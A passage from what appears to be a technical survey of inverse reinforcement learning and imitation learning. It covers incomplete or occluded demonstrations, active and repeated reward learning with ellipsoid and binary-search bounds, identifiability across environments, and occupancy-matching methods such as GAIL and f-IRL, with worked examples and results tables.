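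Lazzati and colleagues object that the target is unrealistic unless the data cover the whole space. With partial coverage, the method can't recover the target exactly. It yields rewards that make the demonstrator only approximately optimal, and only if the data come from a policy close enough to the demonstrator's. They consider this too weak because a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others makes the demonstrator exactly optimal without any knowledge of the environment.

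The objection doesn't contradict the theorem proved by Zhao and colleagues, because their error measure leaves out states that the evaluation policy doesn't visit. Their result is useful for training because, if the evaluation policy is nearly optimal under the true reward, an agent trained on the estimated reward will do nearly as well as possible from the same start. But the result doesn't identify which rewards the data rule out, and the inner and outer sets are better for that purpose.

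### Demonstrations with the wrong frequencies

The estimator η̂ assumes that the recordings are ordinary trips by the demonstrator. But a teacher may concentrate on the difficult parts of a task, or show what to do in separate situations that don't form a trajectory. The recorded actions are then still correct, but the states appear with different frequencies than they would on ordinary trips.

Doko and colleagues show that matching occupancies estimated from a limited set of trajectories can fail even with a demonstration in every state. In a simplified version of their example, the agent starts in state 1, where it can stay or leave for state 2, which is absorbing. The demonstrator always stays in state 1, so its true state-action occupancy is 1 for staying there and 0 for everything else. But if the estimator receives one demonstration in each state and counts them equally, it assigns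 ½ to staying in state 1 and ½ to the action demonstrated in state 2.

| Policy (γ = 0.9) | Stay in 1 | Leave 1 | In 2 | Largest gap from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the data | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Always stay (the demonstrator) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always leave | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Leave with probability 1/11 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The linear-programming method of Syed and colleagues selects the policy whose occupancy has the smallest gap, which here is the last one. This policy sometimes leaves state 1, although the only action demonstrated there was to stay. If state 1 has a reward of 1 and state 2 has none, the policy's return is 5.5, while the demonstrator's is 10. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not help. Ho and Ermon's imitation algorithm measures the mismatch differently but fails in the same way in the original example.

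ROIL avoids this by using the actions and ignoring the frequencies. It considers every policy that takes the demonstrated action wherever there is a demonstration. Among these, it looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with any other policy in the group, under any reward in a given class:

minimise over u the maximum over v and r of (v − u)·r,

where u and v are state-action occupancies of policies that agree with the data. If rewards are weighted sums of k features, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, the worst case always puts all the weight on one feature, with a plus or minus sign. The computer therefore solves 2k linear programmes for the best v in each case and one more for u. In the example, only "always stay" agrees with both demonstrations, so ROIL recovers it.

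Ignoring the frequencies can reduce the return when actions are missing from the data. Doko and colleagues give an example in which one action leads from the start to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a state with a reward of −1 per step. The demonstrator chooses the good state, but the data contain only its actions after it arrives. ROIL has no information about the choice at the start, so it takes each action with equal probability and gets an expected return of 0. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's return is 9. A method that matched frequencies would have chosen the good state, because the data contain many visits to it.

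The proposed solution limits how far the learned policy's feature totals may differ from the estimated ones. The loss is then at most that limit plus the error in the estimated totals. This helps only if the frequencies are roughly right, which the user has to judge from how the recordings were made.

ROIL was tested on a 40 × 40 grid with up to 10,000 samples, and results were averaged over 10 random seeds. On the demonstrator's own trajectories, the linear-programming method did very well. When the states came from a random walk and were labelled with the demonstrator's actions, the occupancy-matching methods did poorly, and more samples did not reliably help. ROIL did well on both kinds of data, though it was cautious when there were few samples. Discarding rewards under which the demonstrator appeared to perform poorly improved ROIL's results considerably.

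### States the observer cannot see

A state can also be missing from the recordings because the observer's view is blocked. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this occlusion, where the observer sees some states perfectly and others not at all. In their example, a robot watches two guards from a fixed position where it can't see part of their patrol route. The guards may spend most of their time in that part, and the recordings would still contain no visits to it.

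Suppose a camera in the five-state example can't see L. Every recording shows the demonstrator in S and then nothing. A learner who knows the transitions can work out that the demonstrator must have gone to L or R after the first step. R is in view and empty, so the missing weight of 0.9 belongs to L. A learner who instead drops the blank steps and rescales the remaining weight would conclude that the demonstrator spends all its time in S and avoids L, its actual goal.

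*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) contrasts two ways of handling such gaps. The simpler one leaves out hidden states and compares the demonstrator with candidate policies only in states the observer can see. Bogert, Lin and colleagues point out in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* that this method can't learn the weight of a reward feature that occurs only in hidden states, because the data don't affect that weight.

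Their alternative is expectation-maximisation, which repeats two steps until the reward stops changing. The expectation step uses the current guess at the reward to calculate how likely each way of filling the gaps is, given what the observer saw before and after. It then averages the feature totals over these completions. The maximisation step fits a new reward to the averaged totals, using the maximum-entropy model of a noisy demonstrator. The result may be only a local optimum, so Bogert and colleagues restart the process from several random guesses and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

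Part of an action can also be hidden. In one test, a robot arm learned how to sort balls by observing people, but no sensor measured their grip. Soft balls needed gentle handling, and a gentle grab takes longer, so the timing of the movements gave a clue to the grip. The robot learned to handle the soft balls gently.

How well this works depends on whether the recordings distinguish the possible completions. If the camera can see neither L nor R, a demonstrator who disappears after S and never appears in G could be in L or could have stayed in R, and the recordings would be identical. The completion then depends on the initial guess at the reward and the rule for choosing between solutions, so the learned preference between L and R isn't evidence about the demonstrator.

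The same issue affects the error bound of Arora and colleagues. They draw random completions of the hidden parts, and their bound on the resulting error shrinks as the number of draws grows. But the draws come from the current estimate of the reward, so more draws make the average under that estimate more precise without necessarily bringing it closer to what the demonstrator did.

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, look directly for the most probable reward by adding up the probabilities of all possible completions, rather than alternating between the two steps. To keep the sum manageable, they search forwards from the last observation before a gap and backwards from the first one after it. They also model sensor noise, which they estimated at 30 per cent in their main experiment.

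In that experiment, a robot learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person, with an average of four hidden states in each. It then sorted 50 artificial onions with each method:

| | Direct sum | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 of 30 | 16 of 25 |
| Good onions put in the bin by mistake | 2 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |

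Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that the robot binned. The difference in precision is large, but each method had only one run, with a different mix of onions.

### Finding the cause of a zero

The first step is to find which states are reachable in the environment. The reachable set starts with every state that has positive starting probability. It then grows by adding every state that some action can lead to from a state already in the set, until no new states appear. Any state left out, such as U, is unreachable. A learner without the transition probabilities can't do this from the demonstrator's data alone, since an untried action might lead to any state.

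If the state is reachable, the next step is to check the sensor. Occlusion leaves time steps with no recorded state, whereas avoidance doesn't. In the example with L out of view, 90 per cent of the weight is missing. With every state in view and long recordings, the weights add up to nearly 1 even though the demonstrator never visits R or G. This check has to come before any rescaling, which would hide the missing weight.

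The next step is to check whether the sample could have missed the state. If an action that the demonstrator takes in a visited state can lead to the missing state, as with J, the recordings missed it. If the shortest route to the state is longer than the recordings, more recordings of the same length would not show it. Otherwise, if none of N recordings visits the state, the demonstrator may still visit it in up to about 3/N of trajectories.

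It is reasonable to attribute the zero to the demonstrator only after these checks, and even then it only sets an upper limit on how often the demonstrator visits R. If R is in plain view and absent from 500 long recordings, the demonstrator goes there on fewer than about 0.6 per cent of trips (at 95 per cent confidence).

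## Choosing tasks and starting points to fill the gaps

Recordings that start in S can't show what the demonstrator would do in R or U, however many the learner collects. A learner who can influence the conditions of the demonstration can, for example, change the starting point. With r_R = 0 and r_L = 1, a trip from S only shows that r_G is at most 1.11. A second trip, from R to G, adds a lower limit of 0, and a third, starting in U, raises that limit to 1. Together, these three short trips restrict r_G as much as the full policy would.

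The learner can also change the task, which requires no trips from R or U. Suppose it adds a bonus b to the demonstrator's reward for each step in G. From S, the trip to G is then worth 8.91 + 8.1b, so the demonstrator prefers G to L once b exceeds 0.011. If the demonstrator still goes to L when the bonus is 0.01 but goes to G when it is 0.02, r_G must be between about 1.09 and 1.10.

### A hidden reward plus a known task

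Amin and colleagues study this second option in a problem they call repeated IRL, where a human and an agent face a series of tasks. The human has an intrinsic reward θ, which is the same in every task and unknown to the agent. In driving, for example, θ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. Each task adds a known reward q, such as a reward for parking the car, and the human acts optimally for θ + q. Tasks can also differ in their starting distribution and transition probabilities, which the agent knows.

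A demonstration of a task reveals the human's state occupancy in that task. Amin and colleagues count occupancy from t = 1, and this section does the same. They also multiply returns by 1 − γ, so a return equals the inner product of reward and occupancy.

Adding the same constant to every state's reward still changes no behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity that remains across all tasks. Suppose θ and θ′ differ by something other than a constant, and take a task with q = −θ′. Under θ′ the total reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. Under θ, some state i has a lower total than another state j. If the task lets the agent either stay in i or move to j for good, staying is suboptimal under θ, so the two rewards have different sets of optimal policies.

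Without task rewards, the scale of θ would also be undetectable, as Amin and Singh found in 2016. Task rewards fix the scale because they come in known units. If all the human's rewards doubled, the bonus needed to attract the human to G would double too, from 0.011 to 0.022. Amin and colleagues fix the remaining constant by setting θ to 0 at a chosen reference state.

### Searching every state at once

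Their Theorem 1 covers an agent that can choose any tasks it likes. If every entry of θ is between −1 and 1, the agent can find all of them to within ε after a number of demonstrations of order log(1/ε). The method is a binary search:

1. Start the human in a state drawn uniformly from all states except the reference state.
2. In each of these states, let one action stay there and the other lead to the reference state, which the human can't leave.
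3. For each state s, set q(s) to minus the midpoint of the range in which θ(s) could still lie. Set q to 0 in the reference state.
4. If the human's occupancy in s is zero, the human left, so θ(s) is at most the midpoint. Otherwise it is at least the midpoint. Keep that half of the range and repeat.

After k tasks, the midpoint of the remaining range is within 2⁻ᵏ of the true value. Seven tasks give an error of at most about 0.0078, which is enough for an accuracy of 0.01. The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on how many states there are.

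In the five-state example, let L be the reference state and subtract 1 from every reward, so that θ is 0.1 in G and −1 in S, R and U. The midpoints for G are 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.094 and 0.109. The human stays in G in the first, fifth and sixth tasks and leaves in the others, so θ(G) is between 0.094 and 0.109, with a midpoint of 0.102. The same seven tasks give estimates for S, R and U within 0.008 of −1.

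The agent has now found the reward of U, which recordings from S do not constrain at all. It can do this because the chosen start sometimes puts the human in U. A zero in the occupancy vector is informative here because the agent knows that the human was in the state and chose to leave.

The test for zero occupancy depends on counting from t = 1. If the count began at t = 0, a human who left G at once would still have an occupancy of 0.025 there, compared with 0.25 for one who stayed. We would then have to test for 0.025 instead of zero.

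Counting seven demonstrations also understates the data needed. Each demonstration is an exact occupancy vector that combines the human's choices from four starting states. A single trip shows the choice from only one of them, so the example needs at least 28 trips. With 1,000 states, it would need at least 6,993.

Amin and Singh had earlier designed a search that changes only the transitions. It first finds the best and worst states by letting the demonstrator choose between pairs of states. In every other state, it then lets the demonstrator choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the demonstrator changes its choice shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. The number of tasks is of order log(d/ε) for d states. Amin and Singh considered it unrealistic for a learner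 to have this much control over the environment.

### When the agent can't choose the tasks

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's return is within ε of the best, the human does nothing. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the human reveals the optimal occupancy. Suppose ε = 0.1 in the five-state example. Going through R to G is acceptable because it earns 0.99 instead of 1, but staying in R is a mistake because it earns 0.

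The agent may never identify θ, because the same task could come up every time. In that case, though, it only has to copy the first demonstration. The aim is therefore to limit the total number of mistakes.

Let d be the number of unknown rewards, one fewer than the number of states. The agent keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains θ:

1. Begin with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every θ with entries between −1 and 1. This is a ball of radius √d.
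2. In each task, follow the best policy for c + q, where c is the centre of the ellipsoid.
3. After a mistake, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre and keep the half that fits the demonstration.
4. Replace that half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it.

To see which half to keep, let Δ be the human's occupancy minus the agent's. The mistake cost more than ε, so (θ + q)·Δ > ε. The agent's policy was the best one for c + q, so (c + q)·Δ ≤ 0. Subtracting gives

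(θ − c)·Δ > ε.

The agent therefore keeps the points x with (x − c)·Δ ≥ 0, and θ is always among them.

The bound on mistakes comes from comparing volumes. By a standard result, each cut divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The ellipsoid can't shrink indefinitely, because the cuts never remove points close to θ. A discarded point x has (x − c)·Δ < 0, and therefore (θ − x)·Δ > ε. The absolute entries of Δ add up to at most 2, so x must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one state. All the closer points in the original range survive, and they include a ball of radius ε/4 even if θ is in a corner of that range. The volume therefore falls by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)ᵈ. If M is the number of mistakes,

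M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε), and so M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes. The number of possible policies doesn't appear in the bound. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, d is the number of features instead, which can be much smaller.

This procedure fills a gap only when the gap causes a mistake. If the agent stays in R and the human goes to L, Δ is 1 at L, −1 at R and 0 elsewhere. The cut compares L with R but does not directly constrain G or U, which can stay unresolved until they matter for a task.

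Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Each task tests whether one state's reward is above or below a threshold. The adversary sets the threshold in the middle of the range that is still possible, so the agent is wrong about half the time. The bound includes a factor of d because the adversary tests the states one by one, whereas the algorithm in Theorem 1 searches them all together. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees only about five mistakes on average, far below 1,065.

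Later work on a similar problem measures total loss instead of counting mistakes. In *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026), the learner recommends an action in each round and then sees the action that is best for a hidden linear utility. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) reduces this to a game in which every answer defines a half-space that contains the hidden utility, much like the cuts above. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) gives an algorithm for utilities and actions of length at most 1. Its total loss stays of order √d for any number of rounds, which is the best order any algorithm can achieve.

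Each mistake adds more than ε to the total loss, so a limit on total loss also limits the number of mistakes. For tasks without a separate task reward, the limit on mistakes is of order √d/ε on that scale. It grows more slowly with d than the ellipsoid bound, but faster as ε shrinks.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) extends the ellipsoid argument to rewards that depend on context, combining a known context vector with an unknown matrix.

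### Identifying the reward in a fixed environment

If an agent can set the task reward but not the transitions or the starting point, whether it can identify θ depends on how much occupancies vary across policies. If every policy's occupancy has the same inner product with some vector v, the agent cannot learn anything about θ in the direction of v, whatever task reward it sets.

Amin and colleagues measure this variation with a number they call the spread. Put the occupancy vectors of K policies side by side as the columns of a matrix, without the reference state, and subtract the average column from each. The spread is the d-th largest singular value of the result, which measures the variation in the direction where the occupancies vary least. If it is above zero, some sequence of tasks, of order d² log(d/ε) in length, brings the estimate of every reward to within

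ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread.

In the five-state example the spread is zero, because no policy from S can change the occupancy of S or U. If we leave out S and U and keep L as the reference, the three occupancy vectors we compare have a spread of 0.58. The agent can then find the rewards of R and G to within 1.74ε. Bonuses can make the human visit R and G, but no bonus can bring the human to U.

The theorem is less practical than it looks. Its proof sets q = −c, so that all policies look equally good to the agent, and then has the agent choose the worst one, although a real agent wouldn't know which one that is.

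### Demonstrating from the point of error

People usually see individual trajectories rather than policies or occupancies. A trajectory can go well or badly by chance, so its total reward doesn't show whether the agent's policy was good. In the trajectory version of the algorithm, the human therefore checks each action. An action is an error if taking it and then acting optimally gives an expected total reward more than ε below the optimal value.

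Amin and colleagues have the human demonstrate from the exact state where the agent went wrong, rather than from the usual start, for two reasons. Trips on which the human spots an error aren't typical of the agent's policy, so the agent may have earned more reward on them than the human does on average. A human trip from the usual start might also never pass through the state where the agent went wrong.

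The five-state example shows the benefit. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent goes from S to R and stays there. Turning towards R lowers the return by only 0.01, so the human doesn't flag it. Staying in R for a step lowers the return by 0.11, from the best possible 1.1 to 0.99. The human flags this error and demonstrates from R by going to G. A demonstration from S would have gone to L and shown nothing about R.

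The ellipsoid argument still applies because it allows a different starting distribution in every task. The agent treats the state where the error occurred as the start of a new task. A policy that starts there with a bad action has a value more than ε below optimal, so the error meets the earlier definition of a mistake.

A single trip gives a noisy estimate of the human's occupancy, and a cut based on it could exclude θ. The agent therefore collects a batch of mistakes, sums the demonstrated occupancies and its own over the batch, and makes one cut. By Theorem 5, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of mistakes is at most of order (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)), up to smaller logarithmic factors.

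The constants are very large. With d = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, each demonstration lasts 48 steps. The proof requires batches of about 313,000 mistakes and allows up to 1,307 cuts, for a total of about 400 million mistakes. The batch size printed in the theorem is only 34, but the inequality in the proof requires the larger number. This is a worst-case bound, so an agent might need far fewer mistakes in practice, but the bound gives no useful assurance to a person who has to correct the agent.

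### Choosing from a limited set of environments

A learner who can't design environments freely may still be able to choose from a list. Amin and Singh's greedy method measures progress by the volume of the feasible reward set. It picks the environment where a demonstration would rule out the most volume in the worst case. An environment never rules out more rewards later than it would have earlier, and these diminishing returns make the greedy choice nearly optimal. If the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume with n demonstrations, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume with n ln(V/ε) demonstrations, where V is the initial volume.

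They tested an approximate version on 10 × 10 mazes in which the learner could move the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5.

These figures are for a learner that sees the demonstrator's whole policy in each maze. Amin and Singh also ran a version in which the learner sees trajectories instead. To estimate how informative a maze would be, that version assigned arbitrary actions to the states a trajectory missed, which can rule out the true reward.

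*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for learning from ordinary trajectories from a noisy demonstrator. The learner first cycles through a list of environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then chooses the environment that would reveal the most about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Even in the worst environment on the list, the performance gap between a policy trained on the learned reward and the best policy shrinks roughly as one over the number of trajectories. The number of environments affects only the first phase.

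They measure information by how strongly the demonstrator's policy responds to a small change in the reward. If the reward changes only in an unreachable state, the response is zero, and more trajectories from that environment won't help. An environment where the state is reachable can supply the missing information. If the state is unreachable in all the candidate environments, that part of the reward stays unknown.

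In one test, the learner chose among 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value. When it picked the most informative maze from the beginning, it did as well with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. The version that cycles through the mazes first, which is the one the theorem covers, took about 60 trajectories to catch up.

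### Choosing the starting state

In a driving simulator, it may be easier to start a person in a chosen situation than to change how the car behaves. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose the first state of each demonstration. The learner is given the transitions and the demonstrator's noise level, and it keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each possible starting state, it calculates how much a demonstration is likely to reveal about whether its current policy's action in each state is right, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. It then requests a demonstration from the most informative starting state.

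A second version weights each possible error in a state by how much time the learner's own policy would spend there. On a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starts, this version found a policy with no loss within 50 queries, each for a single action, and did much better than the unweighted one. For an agent that will always start in S, leaving the gap at U unfilled would make sense.

Simpler rules for choosing a start can fail badly. One earlier method collects demonstrations from places where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. In L, both actions have the same effect, so a noisy demonstrator chooses between them at random, and the method could keep choosing L forever. Bajgar and colleagues saw this in a grid with a "jail" that the agent couldn't leave. Another method starts where the learner's policy might lose the most overall, but the bad decision may come later in the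 trip.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove the first guarantee for active IRL with a noisy demonstrator. The expected number of demonstrations before the learner's policy is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most

4h A²(A − 1)³ S / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, h is the initial uncertainty about the learner's errors, and β is higher for a more accurate demonstrator. For the five-state example with β = 1, ε = 1 (on the scale where going to L earns 9) and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.9 million demonstrations. Given that 50 queries were enough on a grid of 100 states, the bound is probably very loose.

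### Demonstrators in different environments

A learner with no control over the tasks may still have data from several environments. Cao and colleagues required that two environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this requirement into a condition that a computer can check.

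For one noisy demonstrator, the policy fixes the reward except for an unknown value v(s) in each state. If two demonstrators share a reward, the two expressions for it must be equal for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

These are linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom, the constant added to every reward, always remains. The data therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues generated pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, as required, in all 100 trials.

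Two demonstrators in the same environment can be enough to determine the reward of every state and action if they have different discount factors. With two actions, the difference between the two transition matrices must have rank |S| − 1. In the five-state example, the required rank is 4, but the actual rank is only 2 because the rows for L and G are zero and the row for U is the sum of the rows for S and R. Adding a more patient demonstrator in the same five states would therefore not determine every reward.

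The condition assumes that the learner knows both policies in every state. No action leads to U, so trips from S don't provide the equations for U, and the value of U doesn't appear in any other equations. For tasks of fixed length, Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can't identify the reward from one starting state unless every state is reachable from it. Rolland and colleagues identify another gap, which more demonstrators can't close. If the state includes something that actions can't influence, such as the weather, the learner can't tell from the data how much the demonstrator values good weather for its own sake.

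### What the human has to do

| Method | What the learner controls | What the human provides |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search (Amin and colleagues) | Start, transitions and task reward | Optimal choices from every starting state, in each task |
| Ellipsoid (Amin and colleagues) | Nothing | A verdict on every policy, and the exact optimal occupancy after each mistake |
| Ellipsoid with trajectories (Amin and colleagues) | Nothing | A verdict on every action, and an optimal trip from each error |
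| Greedy choice (Amin and Singh) | Transitions, from a list | The whole optimal policy in each environment, or a trip |
| Two-phase choice (Villin and colleagues) | Transitions, from a list | Trips with a known level of noise |
| Choice of start (Bajgar and colleagues) | Starting state | A trip or a single action, with a known level of noise |
| Several demonstrators (Rolland and colleagues) | Nothing | Action probabilities in every state of at least two environments |

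Verdicts may be harder to give than demonstrations, because the human has to know roughly what the best policy would earn to say whether another policy is within ε of it. Amin and colleagues reply that the human only needs to answer yes or no, and that a shortfall the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid surprising the human, but an unnoticed shortfall leaves the learned reward uncorrected.

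Artificial tasks have a different weakness. In the binary search, people choose between staying in one state forever and leaving it forever, and a driver's choice might not reflect the preferences that guide them on the road. Methods that choose a starting state or an ordinary maze stay closer to familiar behaviour, but give the learner less control over which comparisons the human makes.

Demonstrations may not always be the best use of the human's time. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares several kinds of feedback across multiple environments. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the set of possible rewards most, but when feedback was tightly limited, each demonstration narrowed it more than other queries did.

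## Imitating a demonstrator from states alone

A robot that learns to walk from a video has no record of the demonstrator's actions, so it can't use behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It can instead practise until it spends as much time in each state as the demonstrator did, which is called occupancy matching. If the reward depends only on the state, the robot then gets the same return as the demonstrator.

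### Costs as prices

Ho and Ermon showed in 2016 that occupancy matching and IRL are two sides of one optimisation problem. They worked with state-action occupancies and with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The same argument works for states alone if the cost depends only on the state. Among all policies with the demonstrator's occupancy η_E, look for the most random one:

minimise −H(π) subject to η_π(s) = η_E(s) for every state s.

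H(π) is the average entropy of the policy's choices, weighted by how often it makes them. The standard way to handle such constraints is to give each one a multiplier c(s) and add it to the objective:

−H(π) + Σₛ c(s) (η_π(s) − η_E(s)).

The multiplier acts as a penalty on time spent in s. With the multipliers fixed, the learner chooses a policy with a low total penalty and high entropy, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The multipliers then move in the direction of η_π(s) − η_E(s), so they rise in states where the learner spends more time than the demonstrator and fall where it spends less. They stop changing when the two occupancies are equal.

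Take the noisy demonstrator with λ = 1 from the five-state example. With all prices at zero, the learner acts at random:

| | L | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's occupancy at zero prices | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.368 |
| Demonstrator's occupancy | 0.564 | 0.041 | 0.295 |
| First price change | down | up | up |

The learned reward for G falls at first, although G has the highest true reward. It exceeds the learned reward for L only at the end of training, by 0.1, which matches the true difference. Learned rewards from the middle of training are therefore a poor guide to what the demonstrator wants.

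For the flawless demonstrator, the process never ends. With any finite weights, an entropy-regularized learner sometimes takes b in S, so the weights of R and G keep rising relative to that of L. Ho and Ermon's theorem that IRL followed by reinforcement learning exactly reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy assumes that an optimal cost function exists.

Older IRL algorithms follow this procedure literally, solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward function. This is very slow in large environments.

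### Exact matching forbids unsampled states

Ho and Ermon warn against exact matching when the data are a finite sample. In a large environment, most entries of the estimated occupancy are zero, so exact matching would forbid the learner from entering those states, even those the demonstrator sometimes visits.

In the earlier example, action a leads to a sixth state, J, one time in a hundred. An occupancy estimate from recordings that miss J is zero at both J and R. No policy can match this estimate, because a sometimes leads to J and b always leads to R.

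The solution is to limit the prices. Ho and Ermon add a penalty ψ(c) on the cost function and prove that the learner then minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(η_π − η_E), where ψ*(x) = max over c of [c·x − ψ(c)].

Without a penalty, ψ* is infinite unless the occupancies are equal. If prices must be between −1 and 1, ψ* is the sum of the absolute differences between the occupancies. In the example with J, the right policy, which takes action a, then has a mismatch of only 0.018 because of the missing state, compared with 1.8 for a policy that goes through R to G.

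Another option is to restrict costs to weighted sums of known features. The learner then matches feature totals instead of occupancies. This scales well, but it may not reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour if the features leave out something that matters.

### Training against a classifier

Ho and Ermon's own algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a penalty that adapts to the data. It trains a classifier D, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The algorithm repeats three steps:

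1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Update the classifier to tell these records from the demonstrations.
3. Change the policy slightly to reduce its expected cost, where the cost of a pair is log D.

With state occupancies, the best possible classifier is D = η_π/(η_π + η_E), where η_π is the policy's occupancy and η_E is the demonstrator's. Training the policy against it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it stays finite even when one of them is zero somewhere. The policy changes only a little in each round, so the algorithm never has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem between reward updates.

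Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid with many joints, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed less data than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the demonstrator from the true reward had.

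### The cost of missing actions

GAIL's classifier needs the demonstrator's actions. GAIfO, a later version, gives the classifier pairs of successive states instead. The result of Yang and colleagues on state pairs, mentioned earlier, gives the difference between the two as a formula:

KL(d_π(s, a) ‖ d_E(s, a)) = KL(d_π(s, s′) ‖ d_E(s, s′)) + KL(d_π(a | s, s′) ‖ d_E(a | s, s′)).

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and d_π and d_E are the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancies. The last term, averaged over the learner's transitions, is called the inverse-dynamics disagreement.

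The proof uses two factorizations of the joint distribution of s, a and s′. The first is the distribution of (s, a) times p(s′ | s, a), which is the same for both agents and cancels in the ratio, so the joint divergence equals the left side. The second is the distribution of (s, s′) times the probability of the action given the transition, which gives the right side.

In L, both actions have the same effect. Suppose a demonstrator and a learner both go to L, where the demonstrator chooses a 90 per cent of the time and the learner chooses each action half the time. Their state pairs match, but the disagreement is 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.46. The learner chooses b five times as often as the demonstrator, so it uses more energy if b requires more than a.

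The loss can be more serious in games. Bergerault and colleagues show that matching only the states of players in a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, even if those players visit every state. Matching states and actions does guarantee one in that case.

A learner without action data can't calculate the disagreement, but Yang and colleagues prove that once the state pairs match, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's state-action occupancy. Their method therefore matches state pairs and rewards the learner for high entropy. Lowering this upper bound doesn't always lower the disagreement. In L, a learner that always chose action a would have a disagreement of 0.09, but the entropy bonus pushes it towards an even split between actions, where the disagreement is 0.46.

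The method nevertheless did well in simulation. These are average returns for learners that matched different parts of the demonstrator's record:

| What the learner matched | Double pendulum | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions (GAIL) | 9,175 | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| State pairs, with entropy bonus | 9,360 | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
| State pairs (GAIfO) | 4,241 | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |
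| Single states | 1,089 | 1,023 | 2,897 | −5,062 |
| Demonstrator's own return | 9,319 | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |

Matching pairs instead of single states helped on three of these four tasks, and the entropy bonus helped on all of them. On the ant, a four-legged robot, the best state-only method still earned about half as much reward as GAIL. The bonus also makes a learner explore more, so the improvement may not come entirely from reduced disagreement. A grid experiment better isolates the effect of disagreement. GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward when only one action could cause each move, and the gap between them grew as Yang and colleagues added more actions for each move.

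### State-marginal matching with f-IRL

When GAIL succeeds, its classifier can no longer distinguish the learner from the demonstrator. The reward derived from the classifier is then the same everywhere the two agents go, so it can't be used to train a new policy. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) matches state occupancies by adjusting a reward function that can still be used for this afterwards.

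Their tasks last T steps without discounting, and ρ(s) is the expected share of those steps that the learner spends in s, not counting the starting state. The reward depends only on the state. The learner is noisy, with λ as before.

The starting point is a measure of mismatch called an f-divergence:

D_f(ρ_E ‖ ρ) = Σₛ ρ(s) f(u(s)), where u(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ(s).

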